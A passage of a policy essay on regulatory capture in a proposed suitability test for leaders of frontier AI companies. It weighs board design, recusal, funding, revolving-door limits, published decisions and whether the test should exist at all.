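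Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats on an AI board, but no one could take an independent seat without the support of most industry governors. That rule should produce independent governors the companies respect. But on a board that tested leaders, it would also let the companies veto the people who judge their chief executives.

Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its competitors scrutinized. That is plausible for tests of models, which a laboratory can repeat if a competitor cheats, but evidence about character is easier to slant. Musk has already asked a court to remove Altman, and few people would trust a decision to reject Altman if Musk's company had voted for it. Leaders could also go easy on one another because each expects to be accused eventually.

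Requiring interested companies to step aside would leave almost nobody to vote. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX were the members and Altman's case came up. OpenAI would have to withdraw, as would Microsoft, which owns part of it, and SpaceX, whose leader sued Altman. The other three compete with OpenAI, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Rivals could usefully give sworn evidence, but they shouldn't vote.

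A private body probably couldn't make the final decision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to a preliminary ruling by the D.C. Circuit that FINRA likely could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Removing the founder of a frontier developer would be at least as serious, so a government agency would have to review it.

### How to recognize capture in the record

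Each form of capture would leave different traces in the authority's decisions, but most of them could also have an innocent cause.

| Form of capture | What to look for in the record | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on the rules | Waivers or exemptions for most incumbent leaders | Lawmakers wanted to avoid disruption |
| Dependence on company expertise | Approvals that repeat the company's own review, with few outside witnesses | The company's review was thorough |
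| Hope of a job | Officials who approved a company's leaders later work there | Few other employers need their skills |
| Dependence on fees | Fines and warnings for the largest payers, but never a refusal | Large companies have better compliance staff |
| Protection from newcomers | Long waits and many withdrawn applications among startups | Startups file incomplete documents |

Suppose the authority has decided 60 cases involving incumbents' leaders and 40 involving newcomers, and has refused two people, both newcomers. If the refusals had fallen at random, the chance of this would be

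(40/100) × (39/99) = 16%,

which isn't persuasive evidence of bias. With six refusals, all of newcomers, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. An authority that handled so few cases might need many years to reach six refusals. Even then, the newcomers might have had worse records. In an earlier paper, *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter argued that drug regulators can end up favoring established companies without being captured.

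Comparing similar cases would be more informative. If the authority refused a startup's founder for misleading a regulator once but approved Company A's founder, who had done it twice, it would have to explain the difference.

### Remedies for capture

Public funding is more practical for a suitability test than for testing models. Thoroughly investigating 60 people at $100,000 each would cost $6 million, which Congress could pay without relying on the developers. Politicians would still have leverage through the annual budget, but a multi-year appropriation would reduce it. Thomas prefers a levy on companies that sell computing power. This is better than dividing the bill among three developers because the authority would lose little income if Company A lost its license and other customers rented its chips.

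Limits on job moves should apply mainly to departing officials. The administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned after about three months. Banning anyone with industry experience can leave a technical agency with few qualified candidates. Barring officials from joining a developer for two years after judging its leaders would address the conflict of interest more directly. It would also deter fewer recruits than a similar rule for AI engineers, since investigators can also work for banks and casinos.

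Published decisions would help outsiders compare similar cases. The authority should publish its waivers, waiting times and withdrawn applications as well as its refusals, because an applicant who expects to fail may withdraw before the authority decides. Someone must also be willing to use this material. The incoming Democratic chairs in Congress have promised to examine ties between the White House and industry, as Lau and colleagues report, but such interest may fade.

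Competing private assessors would reduce the authority's dependence on one group of experts. The Cato Institute proposes a network of specialized private bodies to evaluate models under different federal agencies. It acknowledges the risk of forum shopping, in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. Company A's founder would benefit in the same way if the company could choose the founder's assessor. The authority could instead choose the assessor at random, pay for the assessment and make the final decision itself. Cato would likewise have a federal agency make any decision to exclude a company from the market.

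A deadline for reviews would help small developers more than the lower fees they may ask for. In the startup example, waiving the whole $1 million fee would save as much as shortening the wait by one day. The authority could also vet investors once and let them fund several startups without a new review each time. Letting a startup train its model during the review would remove most of the delay, at the risk of giving an unsuitable founder a powerful model.

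### Better design or no test?

Supporters of the test can argue that dropping it wouldn't protect the rest of the licensing system from capture. The companies would still lobby over model tests and hire the officials who ran them, and those tests depend more on the companies' expertise than a suitability test does. If a publicly funded agency applied a closed list of convictions and official findings, the companies would have relatively little to influence after the law passed. Companies can also influence regulation without a statute, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they got the restrictions of June 2026 lifted through private negotiations.

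The case against a test is that a captured one could be worse than none. Company A's founder could answer doubts from directors or journalists by pointing to the authority's approval. Startups would still face delays after the test had stopped protecting anyone. Lawmakers might not repeal it, because the incumbents would by then have a reason to defend it. Wheeler's alternative, common standards of behavior, would not officially certify anyone's good character.

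The choice depends largely on whether the authority would ever refuse the leader of an established developer. Congress's decision on whether to cover sitting owners would be an early sign. If Congress exempted them, much of the test's burden would fall on startups. The test could still stop an unsuitable buyer from taking over an established developer, but Congress could get that benefit without delaying startups if it tested only people who buy or inherit control of an existing licensed developer.
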